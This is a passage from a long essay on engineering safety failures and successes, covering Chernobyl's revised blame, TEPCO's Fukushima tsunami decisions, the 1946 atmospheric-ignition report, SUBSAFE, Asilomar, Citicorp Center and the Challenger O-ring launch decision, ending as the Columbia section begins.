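In August 1986 Soviet experts went to Vienna to present their account of the accident, which was franker than many people had expected. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* quoted analysts who thought the Soviet authorities now recognized that operator error was not the only cause. But the experts did not mention the fault in the rods, and they said there had been no precursor to the accident in 100 reactor-years of RBMK operation. The IAEA's advisers found the account plausible, did not look for another, and within about a week wrote a report that located the root cause in the "human element".

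Outside analysts then tried to reproduce the power surge that the Soviet experts had described. Some could not get a large enough surge from steam alone, and while looking for what was missing they suggested the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987. The 1992 report revised many of the charges against the operators:

| Charge against the operators | 1986 report | 1992 report |
|---|---|---|
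| Running the reactor below 700 megawatts | Forbidden | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
| Letting the power fall to 30 megawatts | Operator error | Probably not an operator error |
| Switching off the emergency cooling | A violation | Allowed with the chief engineer's approval, and irrelevant to the accident |
| Disabling the automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | A violation, without which the reactor would have survived | Required at low power; the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner |
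| Leaving too few rods in the core | A violation | A violation, but the operators did not know how dangerous it was |

The advisers still thought the operators had shown very poor judgement, especially in changing the test plan on the spot while the reactor was in an unfamiliar state. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, disputed parts of even the second report, writing in Nuclear Engineering International. He had an obvious interest in blaming the design, but the evidence about the rods had come to support him more.

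The 1986 report also introduced the term "safety culture", meaning the shared habits and priorities that determine how much attention safety gets in an organization. At first the advisers applied it mainly to operators, who needed better training, audits to prevent complacency, and constant awareness that any departure from procedure might be dangerous. According to the IAEA (1998), the advisers expanded the idea in 1988 and then devoted a report to it, *Safety Culture* (IAEA 1991). By 1992 they were also applying it to designers, manufacturers and regulators, and they concluded that the whole Soviet nuclear industry had lacked it.

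"Poor safety culture" risks being a circular explanation, because it is easy to diagnose in any organization that has just had an accident. It is more convincing when the evidence does not depend on the outcome. At Chernobyl, the staff left the emergency cooling switched off for about 11 hours while the reactor ran at half power. This played no part in the explosion, but an inspector who noticed it the afternoon before could have correctly concluded that the plant's safety culture was poor.

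### Fukushima and the promise of complete safety

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the cores of three reactors melted. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had told the government in 1966 that several safety systems would reliably cool the reactors and contain their radioactivity.

Backup systems offer much less protection if the same event can disable all of them. Suppose each of three backups fails one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, all three fail together only one time in a million. But if a single flood would disable all three, they will fail together at least as often as such a flood occurs. TEPCO admitted in its *Reassessment of Fukushima Nuclear Accident and Outline of Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2012) that the designers had not properly considered such common causes.

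TEPCO's estimate of the largest likely tsunami was 3.1 metres in 1966 and up to 5.7 metres in 2002. The second figure assumed that no tsunami would start along the ocean trench off Fukushima. Five months later a government earthquake research body said it could not rule one out. In 2004 a tsunami flooded a seawater pump at a nuclear plant in India, and by 2006 TEPCO knew from a study group that an unexpectedly high wave could cut all power at a plant. In 2008 its staff calculated that a tsunami starting at the trench would reach a flood height of 15.7 metres, roughly the height reached three years later.

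TEPCO asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question. Seeking a second opinion was reasonable, because the 15.7-metre figure, though hard to overlook with hindsight, came from one hypothetical scenario in 2008. Leaving the plant unprotected in the meantime was much less reasonable. The danger also had what engineers call a cliff edge, meaning that a wave just below the level of the site does little damage but a slightly higher one can disable almost everything. TEPCO's later protective measures included watertight doors, batteries on upper floors and fire engines parked on high ground. The company could have taken these measures without first settling the exact height of the wave.

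According to the 2012 reassessment, one reason for the lack of preparation was that TEPCO's managers thought admitting a need for measures against severe accidents would make it difficult to explain that the existing plant was "completely safe". The Register (2012) quotes an earlier TEPCO document, from October 2012, in which the company admitted it had feared an immediate shutdown if its tsunami studies became public. DW's *Fukushima report faults TEPCO* (2012) quotes a similar fear that the plant would have to close until the new measures were in place. According to UPI, managers also worried that a plan for severe accidents would alarm local people and help the anti-nuclear movement.

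Public reassurance can therefore discourage a company from making its plant safer. A company that has called its plant fairly safe can describe a new pump or wall as an improvement, but if it has promised complete safety, the addition looks like an admission that the promise was false. The company then has a reason to delay, and the longer it waits, the more embarrassing the addition becomes. The promise also affects the staff, who have to work as if it were true. TEPCO's emergency training became a formality because the company had assumed that no severe accident would happen. Earlier scandals over falsified data and hidden faults led to reforms, but managers did not see the scandals as signs of a weakening safety culture, because they believed that the plants were already safe.

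It is hard to say how far TEPCO's managers believed their own assurances. People who fear that a study will close their plant must at least suspect that the study could be right, which brings them close to concealment. But the neglected training and missing equipment suggest that the managers did not expect to need them. Claims Journal (2012) reports that the company was obsessed with fixing minor faults to improve its operating record, so it was not indifferent to every kind of safety problem. A manager could have been confident about the plant and still preferred not to test that confidence.

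The admissions need some caution because a reform task force wrote them after the disaster, when it had good reason to show that the company had changed. But TEPCO had earlier insisted that it had done its best, and CBS News' *Japan utility* describes the October statement as the first acknowledgement that the company could have avoided the crisis. A company facing claims for damages had little to gain by inventing such a confession. The task force proposed a safety office outside the nuclear division, led by someone from outside the company who would report directly to the president. It also wanted specialists at each plant to discuss the plant's risks with the public, and promised that the company would no longer hesitate to release bad news.

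## Projects whose builders searched for their own errors, 1942 to 1978

Histories of disaster rarely include builders who looked for their own mistakes and found them in time. Four American cases can be compared with the disasters. A good outcome does not by itself prove that the search helped, because the danger may never have been real, so it helps to ask what would have happened in each case if nobody had looked.

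### Igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 a few physicists met at Berkeley, California, to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether its heat could make the nitrogen in the air fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread around the planet. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, according to Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. (Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023) puts the trip in 1943, but Hans Bethe, who was at the Berkeley meeting, also remembered 1942.)

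Bethe made a quick calculation and found the reaction incredibly unlikely, he told Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Teller then asked another physicist, Emil Konopinski, to do a more thorough calculation. In August 1946, thirteen months after the first bomb test, Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report.

They concentrated on the reaction they feared most, in which two nitrogen nuclei form magnesium and helium:

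¹⁴N + ¹⁴N → ²⁴Mg + ⁴He + 17.7 MeV

(An MeV, or million electronvolts, is a unit of energy that physicists also use for very high temperatures.) Nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei fuse. The three men therefore assumed that every collision violent enough to overcome the nuclei's electrical repulsion would cause fusion, and that each fusion would release the full 17.7 MeV. Both assumptions exaggerated the danger. They then calculated how fast the air would lose energy. Hot nuclei heat the electrons around them, the electrons give off X-rays, and the X-rays escape because air is transparent to them. The report's "safety factor" was

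S = energy lost per second ÷ energy released per second

The reaction dies out as long as S stays above 1. S was in the thousands at lower temperatures and fell to about 1.6 at around 10 MeV, or roughly 100 billion degrees. That is a narrow margin, but Wiescher and Langanke point out that a bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees.

A second obstacle was that the helium nuclei, which carried most of the energy, would travel about 57 metres through air before giving it up, so a smaller ball of hot air would lose them. Heating a ball of that radius to 10 MeV would take all the energy from splitting more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium, whereas the first bomb split about one kilogram. By the report's estimate, at most 1% of a bomb's energy would be available to heat the air.

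The 1946 report assumed the worst case for the doubtful reactions. Eight years later, the designers of Castle Bravo left out a reaction that they wrongly thought would not happen. The report's last page still left open a "distant possibility" that the air could burn in some less simple way, and it called further work highly desirable because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. It also warned that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might cause worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination.

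It is harder to tell how settled the question was before the July 1945 test. Bethe said in 1991 that he had been completely certain. But in October 1945 Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. The letter is closer to the event than Bethe's interview, though Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb and had a reason to make it look safe by comparison. Compton recalled that he and Oppenheimer had agreed that experiments were needed, but according to Wiescher and Langanke, physicists at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not measure the fusion rates until the 1950s. The rates were lower than the report had assumed.

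In a popular version of the story, Compton had been willing to go ahead if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. The novelist Pearl Buck reported this in 1959, according to Nautilus. Horgan gives the figure as slightly less than one in three million. Bethe replied that Buck had misunderstood Compton and that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible".

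In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) warn that a tiny calculated risk means little if the argument behind it has a much larger chance of being wrong. This also applies to Bethe's estimate of zero risk. He was right about the physics, but his confidence was justified only to the extent that his argument was reliable, and the best evidence of its reliability was the size of the margins and the independent checks.

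The atmosphere would have survived the test even if nobody had asked Teller's question. In 1979, two physicists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting even the oceans would take twenty times more deuterium (heavy hydrogen) than they contain, and a bomb of 20 million megatons. The wartime check still gave the physicists a good reason to go ahead, which they had lacked in 1942.

### SUBSAFE

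On 10 April 1963 the American nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep dive off New England, and all 129 people aboard died. It had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints that had to withstand the full pressure of the sea. During its last overhaul the shipyard had tested 145 of them with ultrasound, a new method, but only where testing would not delay the ship. About 14% of the tested joints were below standard. If the rest were no better, the submarine sailed with more than 400 bad joints.

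The Navy's court of inquiry thought a pipe had probably burst in the engine room and that the spray had disabled electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor. The crew then tried to force water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air system seems to have frozen and blocked the flow. Some later analysts believe an electrical fault came first.

A resolution in the Congressional Record (2003) credits the loss with leading to SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety programme, which began within months. SUBSAFE covers only the parts that keep the sea out and those that bring a submarine back to the surface if water gets in. It excludes sonar and weapons unless they affect one of those functions. This narrow scope lets the Navy demand far more evidence for each part than it could if the programme covered the whole submarine.

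For every part inside that boundary, the builder must produce what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, meaning records of measurements, tests or observations that someone else can verify. An experienced welder's assurance is not enough. If the records for a valve are missing, the Navy treats the valve as unproven, even if it is probably fine. The burden of proof is therefore on whoever says the submarine is safe. Whenever workers reopen a certified system for repairs, they must get authorization, record what they disturb, and show again that the system is sound.

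SUBSAFE also divides authority. A programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule but cannot waive a technical requirement. A separate technical authority decides which designs are acceptable, and a safety and quality office checks that the evidence exists. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, whose office set the technical requirements, described the programme to Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003). At Quebec, by contrast, Theodore Cooper had both chosen the higher stresses and persuaded the government not to hire someone to check them. Auditors also inspect each submarine before certification, and NASA's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002) describes arrangements for a NASA team to observe these inspections.

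The Navy counts 16 submarines lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, an average of one every three years. In the next forty years it lost one, the Scorpion, which sank in 1968, killing 99 men. The Scorpion did not have full SUBSAFE certification, and experts still disagree about why it sank.

This comparison exaggerates SUBSAFE's success, because the earlier period includes primitive submarines and two world wars. Between the end of the Second World War and April 1963, the Navy lost three submarines: the Cochino after a battery explosion and fire in 1949, the Stickleback in a collision in 1958, and the Thresher. Those losses came in less than 18 years, and the Navy lost only one more in the next 40. If the four losses had been randomly distributed over the whole period, there would be about a 9% chance of one or none in the last 40 years. Before-and-after comparisons also unfairly favour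 programmes started because of a disaster, since the earlier period must include at least one.

Nuclear submarines also spent less time on the surface, where collisions are more likely, and navigation and training improved. SUBSAFE might not have saved the Cochino or the Stickleback, because neither loss began with a leaking pipe.

The best evidence for the programme is that it addressed known faults. The Navy had found bad joints on the Thresher and an air system that could freeze, and under SUBSAFE it had to fix both across the fleet. In January 2005 the San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at high speed. The impact crushed its bow and killed one sailor, but the pressure hull held and the crew got it to the surface. SUBSAFE is meant to keep the sea out and ensure that a submarine can surface, but one escape cannot show how much of the credit belongs to the programme.

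### Asilomar

By 1973 biologists could cut DNA from one species, join it to DNA from another and multiply the result in bacteria. They usually used *E. coli*, a species whose relatives live in the human gut. According to The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?*, one fear was that altered *E. coli* could transmit cancer.

Paul Berg of Stanford University had already postponed an experiment because of such a fear. He had planned to modify *E. coli* with DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, and other biologists objected. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers everywhere to hold off on the experiments that worried the group most. Russo's *Reconsidering Asilomar* describes this call as remarkably swift. Researchers seem to have complied, although nobody could force them to.

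In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how recombinant DNA research could resume. They agreed that the design of every experiment should include containment that matched its estimated risk. The organizers published the rules that June in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975).

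| Estimated risk | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards are well understood and very small | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New organisms that should be no more dangerous than the original | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates spray |
| Moderate | A real chance of making something harmful | Gloves, air pressure that keeps leaks inside, weakened bacteria |
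| High | Possible severe harm to staff or the public | Airlocks, showers, treated exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

Scientists bred the weakened bacteria to survive poorly outside the laboratory. Unlike an airlock, which works only if people use it properly, such bacteria give some protection even when someone spills them. Louis Slotin's spacers would have protected him in the same way if he had left them in place. The conference also deferred a few experiments, including copying DNA from very dangerous microbes.

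The rules became the model for the guidelines of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*. Within a few years many biologists thought the rules had been unnecessary. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 appeal, later regretted signing it and argued that nobody had any evidence of danger. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff thought the rules too weak, because nobody can recall a new form of life once it has escaped.

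Experiments supported Watson. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH gave mice *E. coli* carrying the DNA of a virus that readily infects mice, and found that the bacteria were far less effective at infecting them than the virus itself. The NIH began to relax its guidelines at the end of the 1970s. The rules therefore probably contributed little to the lack of an epidemic.

A weakness in Watson's argument is that nobody had done the mouse experiments in 1974, so the lack of evidence then mostly meant that nobody had looked. The pause lasted only about seven months. The restrictions that followed hindered research more, especially for cancer researchers, who waited years to do some experiments. But the NIH could loosen the rules when the results came in, more easily than anyone could have removed a harmful organism from the world.

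### Citicorp Center

The 59-storey Citicorp Center in Manhattan, finished in 1977, stands on four columns, one under the middle of each side rather than at the corners. V-shaped steel braces carry much of the load down to the columns. The building's structural engineer, William LeMessurier, had designed the braces for winds that strike a face, as the building code required. In 1978 a student's question led him to look again at winds that strike a corner.

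A wind blowing at a corner of the building pushes on two faces at once, with about 0.71 of its full force on each. Some braces take load from both faces, so LeMessurier calculated that they would carry about 40% more load than in a wind blowing straight at one face.

LeMessurier had also just learned that the builders had bolted the brace joints instead of welding them, a cheaper method that his own office had approved. The extra wind load affected the joints much more than the braces. Suppose the wind pulls on a joint with a force of 100 while the building's weight presses it together with a force of 75. The bolts have to resist the difference, 25. If the wind force rises by 40%, to 140, the weight stays the same and the bolts have to resist 65, an increase of 160%, which was LeMessurier's figure for the joints.

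In 1978 William LeMessurier, the structural engineer of the Citicorp tower in New York, concluded that a storm of a strength expected once every 16 years could bring the building down if a power cut stopped the heavy moving weight that steadied it. The chance of such a storm within ten years was 48%. He told Citicorp, and from August to October welders worked at night to fix steel plates over more than 200 joints. Officials drew up a secret evacuation plan. A hurricane approached in September but turned out to sea.

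LeMessurier redid his calculations when asked an awkward question, although he had far more to lose than most of the engineers at Quebec, who used theirs to explain away bent steel. But the danger may have been smaller than he thought. About forty years later, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reanalysed the design with modern wind-tunnel data and found that winds on a corner put no more load on the main braces than winds on a face. The simple calculation above assumes that the wind pushes as hard on a corner as on a face. Their result does not establish how strong the bolted joints were, and it does not make the repair a mistake, since LeMessurier had to decide on the evidence he had in 1978.

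The secrecy is harder to defend. Citicorp presented the welding as a modest improvement, and a newspaper strike helped keep reporters away. The public learned the full story only in 1995, when Joseph Morgenstern told it in The New Yorker. Secrecy may have prevented a panic, but it also denied people who lived and worked nearby the chance to leave. Eugene Kremer, an architecture professor, criticized the misleading statements and pointed out that other engineers could not learn from the case. Fear of panic might justify a few weeks of silence during the repairs, but hardly the sixteen years that followed. The silence also prevented anyone outside the small group involved from checking LeMessurier's estimate of the danger.

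## The space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, 1981 to 2003

In 1977, a test of a rocket for the space shuttle showed that its makers had miscalculated how a joint would behave, but they kept the design.

The shuttle was a reusable spacecraft that the American space agency, NASA, launched with two solid-fuel boosters. Morton Thiokol built the boosters in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the work. On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) traced the disaster to a joint between two segments of the right booster, where seals had failed to hold back hot gas.

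### The booster joint

Workers assembled each booster from steel segments at the launch site. At each "field joint" between segments, the rim of one slotted into a groove around the rim of the next. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, sealed the gap. Putty shielded the rings from the burning fuel, and the designers did not expect hot gas to touch either one. At ignition, the rising pressure was supposed to push the first ring, the primary, into the gap. If it failed to seal, the secondary ring would take over.

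They also expected the pressure to close the joint more tightly. In 1977 engineers filled a booster case with water at one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor, but the joint opened by as much as 0.052 inches at the primary ring. Thiokol's engineers did not think this would cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, said that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He also drafted two memos for his branch chief to sign. The first warned of "catastrophic failure". The Rogers Commission found no reply to either memo.

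In December 1982, after more tests, Marshall formally accepted that the secondary ring might not seal once the motor had reached about 40% of its maximum pressure. NASA reclassified the joint as one in which a single failure could destroy the shuttle, then waived its rule that such a part must have a backup. Its managers still believed the secondary ring would provide a backup unless every dimension in a joint was at the worst end of its permitted range. Michael Weeks, who signed the waiver, recalled that people considered the boosters one of the least worrisome parts of the programme.

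### How NASA came to accept the erosion

Ships recovered the boosters from the sea after nearly every launch, so inspectors could examine the rings. They found erosion, where hot gas had eaten into the rubber, and "blow-by", where gas had passed a ring before it sealed. The table lists the main cases. Some were in the nozzle joint, which attached the nozzle to the booster and had a more reliable secondary seal.

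| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Erosion of 0.053 inches in a field joint | Nobody raised it at the next flight's readiness review |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Managers accepted that erosion might recur |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Blow-by in two field joints at 53°F; heat reached a secondary ring | Thiokol called it "not desirable but … acceptable" |
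| 51-B, April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inches | Marshall imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |
| 61-A, October 1985 | Blow-by in two field joints at 75°F | Nobody mentioned it at the next top-level review |

After flight 41-B, Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. In the laboratory, a ring missing 0.095 inches, only about 5% more, had still sealed at about three times the motor's pressure. In another test, a ring sealed with 0.125 inches cut away. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, compared that figure with the 0.053 inches of erosion on the second flight and told the Commission that the margin was a factor of two and a half.

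On flight 51-B, a ring lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. Mulloy explained that the maximum applied only to a ring that sealed, and this one never had. He blamed the leak test before launch, which used air at 100 pounds per square inch. That pressure could leave the putty intact, and the putty could then hide a faulty ring. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that the failure also made the analysis of the field joints suspect. Mulloy replied that the field joints were already tested at 200 pounds per square inch.

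The stronger test itself caused damage. It blew holes in the putty, and at ignition these holes directed jets of hot gas at the rings. As Marshall raised the test pressure for the nozzle joint from 50 pounds to 100 and then 200, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Engineers at Thiokol and Marshall knew about the holes but wanted to be sure each ring could seal. The holes also gave them an innocent explanation for the growing damage.

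In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, warned his vice-president that a similar failure in a field joint could kill the crew. In August, Thiokol and Marshall told NASA headquarters that the lack of a good secondary seal was the most critical problem, but also that it was safe to keep flying. Thiokol also formed a team to redesign the joint, but by October its members were complaining of obstruction, and one of their reports began with "HELP!"

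In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. Brian Russell, who had drafted the request, told the Commission he did so "because I was asked to do it". Staff recorded the problem as closed five days before Challenger's last launch. Mulloy said that he had rejected the idea and that the staff had made a mistake.

### The conference of 27 January 1986

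On the afternoon before the launch, forecasts for the night went as low as 18°F. The rings had never been colder than 53°F at launch. That evening Thiokol's engineers in Utah held a teleconference with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. The Rogers Commission reconstructed the discussion from testimony.

Boisjoly argued that cold rubber would be too stiff to move into the gap quickly, and compared using it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The primary ring would therefore take longer to seal, and by then the joint might have opened too far for the secondary ring to work. By Thiokol's estimate, the secondary ring would seal reliably only in the first 0.17 seconds after ignition and had little chance of sealing after 0.33 seconds. Boisjoly also described the 53°F flight, on which jet-black soot had spread between the rings around almost a third of one joint.

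Thiokol had tested the effect of temperature in 1985 by squeezing an O-ring between two plates and then moving them apart as fast as a joint opens. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. But shuttles had flown safely at 75°F and below, so the test could not show at what temperature flying became dangerous.

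NASA's managers also had evidence. Rings had sealed in two gas tests at 30°F, though not in a real joint, and soot had passed the rings on the 75°F flight as well as on the cold one. Boisjoly answered that he had inspected the hardware from both flights and that the damage on the cold flight was much worse. When the managers asked him to quantify his concern, he said he could not.

Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F. The figure was easy to attack because it was simply the temperature of the coldest earlier flight, which also had the worst field-joint damage. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 flights without it, and that meeting it might mean waiting until April. Allan McDonald,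 Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, later said he could see why NASA disputed 53°F, but not how it could accept a launch below 40°F, the lowest temperature for which anyone claimed to have qualified the motor.

Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson repeated their objections until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol recommended launching. McDonald declined to sign the approval, and another manager, Joseph Kilminster, signed it.

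Lund later explained, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Thiokol had had to prove that it was ready in all his earlier dealings with Marshall, and he said he did not notice the reversal until days afterwards. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that proof of the kind he had looked for could not have existed. Five of the boosters' six field joints held, so a proof that the cold would make the seals fail would have been wrong about most of them.

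Mulloy telephoned the shuttle programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, at about 11.30 that night to warn him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes. He did not mention the O-rings, because he considered that question settled at his own level.

### The flights without damage

The participants compared temperatures only among the seven flights that had damaged field-joint rings. The coldest and the warmest of these had the most damage, so temperature seemed not to matter. The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley reanalysed the evidence in a 1989 paper, whose introduction Cherry reprints in *Challenger*. They used all 23 earlier flights whose boosters were recovered, including the 16 without damage.

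Data in *Case study*, a set of course notes on the disaster, show that all 16 undamaged flights had launched at 66°F or above. Field-joint damage had therefore occurred on all four flights launched at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 19 warmer ones. (The Rogers Commission counted 20 warmer flights, apparently including one whose boosters sank.) If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 250.

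The stronger leak test complicates this comparison, because all four cold flights came after its introduction. But the pattern also appears among the 15 flights that had the 200-pound test in their field joints. Six of them had damage, including the four coldest. If temperature had no effect, the chance that the four coldest would all be among the six would be only about 1 in 90.

To estimate the risk at 31°F, the temperature of the joint at Challenger's launch, statisticians have to extend a curve 22 degrees beyond the data. A fit by Montana State University gives the probability p that a given field-joint ring is damaged at temperature T (in °F) as

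p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = 5.205 − 0.118T

The fitted risk for each primary ring is about 3% at 75°F, 26% at 53°F and 82% at 31°F, or roughly five of the six rings at 31°F. The estimate for 31°F is very uncertain. If the fitted risk at 70°F is right but the slope varies within its 95% margin of error, the risk at 31°F could be anywhere from about 14% to 99%.

The secondary ring might still prevent disaster if the primary ring was damaged. Dalal and his colleagues estimated that the chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 31°F was at least 13%, and that waiting for 60°F would have cut it to about 2%. With six joints, a 13% overall risk is only about 2.3% per joint (1 − 0.977⁶ ≈ 0.13). They also calculated a range of possible values for the risk at 31°F, with a mean of at least 16%.

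They used only evidence that existed the night before the launch, but they already knew to examine temperature. Cherry wonders whether people would have seen the trend even in the incomplete data if the 75°F flight had damaged one ring instead of two.

### Feynman's appendix

Feynman wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

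The safety officer at the launch range had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring the risk slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that for crewed flights they relied on engineering judgement instead of numerical probabilities. "Statistics don't count for anything," a former head of reliability at NASA said in IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989). NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or 1 in 67.5, as *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft engineer, points out.

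The engineers did not all agree. For the main engines alone, those at the manufacturer estimated a risk of 1 in 10,000, and those at Marshall estimated 1 in 300.

Feynman also attacked a claim that the O-rings had "a safety factor of three". In one experiment, a ring had failed only when cut as deep as its radius, and the erosion on flight 51-C had reached a third of that depth. He compared this to a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load. Its builders could not claim a safety factor of three, because they had designed the beam not to crack at all. A safety factor allows for unknown loads and weaknesses, and an unexpected crack shows that one of these has already used up part of that allowance.

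Thiokol's erosion model did not justify the claim either. The model used a curve fitted to data from a similar material, and some of those data points lay at twice the curve's value and others at half. A ring could therefore easily erode twice as deeply as predicted, even without counting the uncertainty about the holes in the putty.

Challenger's main engines worked perfectly on its last flight, so hindsight had less influence on what Feynman found when he examined them. The American aviation regulator counted any crack in a turbine blade as a failure, and NASA at first required test engines to run for twice as long as the time allowed in service. After cracks appeared, NASA allowed one set of blades to run for 1,375 seconds, the running time after which inspectors had found the earliest crack. It then counted only a broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed.

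### Diane Vaughan and her critics

Diane Vaughan, the sociologist who coined "normalization of deviance", began studying Challenger thinking it was probably a case of misconduct. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she concluded that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules. A waiver, for example, was the official procedure for flying with a known problem, though the word sounds like a way around a safety rule.

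She described a cycle that the booster engineers repeated for years. They saw a sign of danger, formally acknowledged it, analysed it and officially accepted the risk, and then the shuttle flew. After flight 41-B, for instance, Thiokol filed a problem report, calculated the greatest possible erosion, and compared it with the laboratory test. Managers accepted the result, and the next shuttle returned safely. From then on, erosion up to the calculated depth was considered normal, and the discussion would restart only if something worse happened.

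Signs that look obvious in a list of accidents were also less clear at the time. Flights without damage followed flights with it. The cold before flight 51-C seemed unlikely to recur, since Thiokol described it as the worst temperature change in Florida's history. By late 1985 damage was so frequent that another case was no surprise. Each level of management also passed a shorter summary to the next. After 51-C, Marshall's managers received an 18-page analysis that mentioned the cold, but the single page that reached headquarters did not mention it.

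Vaughan's main evidence that the participants believed the launch was safe is that they had said so in internal documents for years, before they had a disaster to explain. The Rogers Commission also concluded that Mulloy and his colleagues thought they had ample margin. After flight 51-C, Mulloy sent an urgent request for a summary of every case of erosion, which someone hiding the problem would have been unlikely to do. Even Boisjoly told the Commission that he had been comfortable flying in normal temperatures. The managers also had little to gain from knowingly taking a serious risk, because losing a shuttle would delay the programme far more than waiting for a warmer day.

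The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan had substituted culture for power. He argued that engineers had recognised the danger and said so, and that their superiors had overruled them. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, the Commission's view was that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. The evidence that they should have known is much stronger than the evidence that they knew.

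Production pressure is the critics' best argument. The Commission devoted a chapter to it, and Boisjoly thought the managers who overruled him were under a lot of pressure to launch. Vaughan did not deny the pressure, but argued that it had become part of how people judged risk, so they did not feel they were trading safety for schedule. Feynman similarly wrote that officials altered safety criteria "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments" to keep flights on time. The theory is hard to test on this point, because pressure that people no longer notice leaves much the same records as honest technical judgement.

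The culture did not prevent people from seeing the danger, since Boisjoly and McDonald saw it. Vaughan answered that Boisjoly, like everyone else, had accepted erosion within past experience, and objected when the forecast temperature fell outside it. His colleagues then rejected his case because NASA's engineering culture required numbers and he had only photographs and a few tests. This explains why the managers were unconvinced, but it does not excuse Mason for asking an engineer to stop thinking like one, or Mulloy for not telling Aldrich about a two-hour argument over the seals. Mason and Mulloy probably believed that the launch was safe, but they also protected that belief from people who might have questioned it.

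The astronauts had no chance to question it either. John Young, who led NASA's astronaut office, wrote after the accident that nobody he knew had heard of the "secret seal".

### Columbia

After Challenger, NASA redesigned the joint with a third O-ring and heaters, and created a safety office at headquarters. Boisjoly, in *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk*, still found "inadequate rethinking of risk". In the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), a risk analyst who visited NASA in 1988 recalls learning that its head of mission safety and some astronauts were worried about the tiles that protected the shuttle from heat.

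On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam fell from its fuel tank and struck the left wing. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during the return to Earth, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

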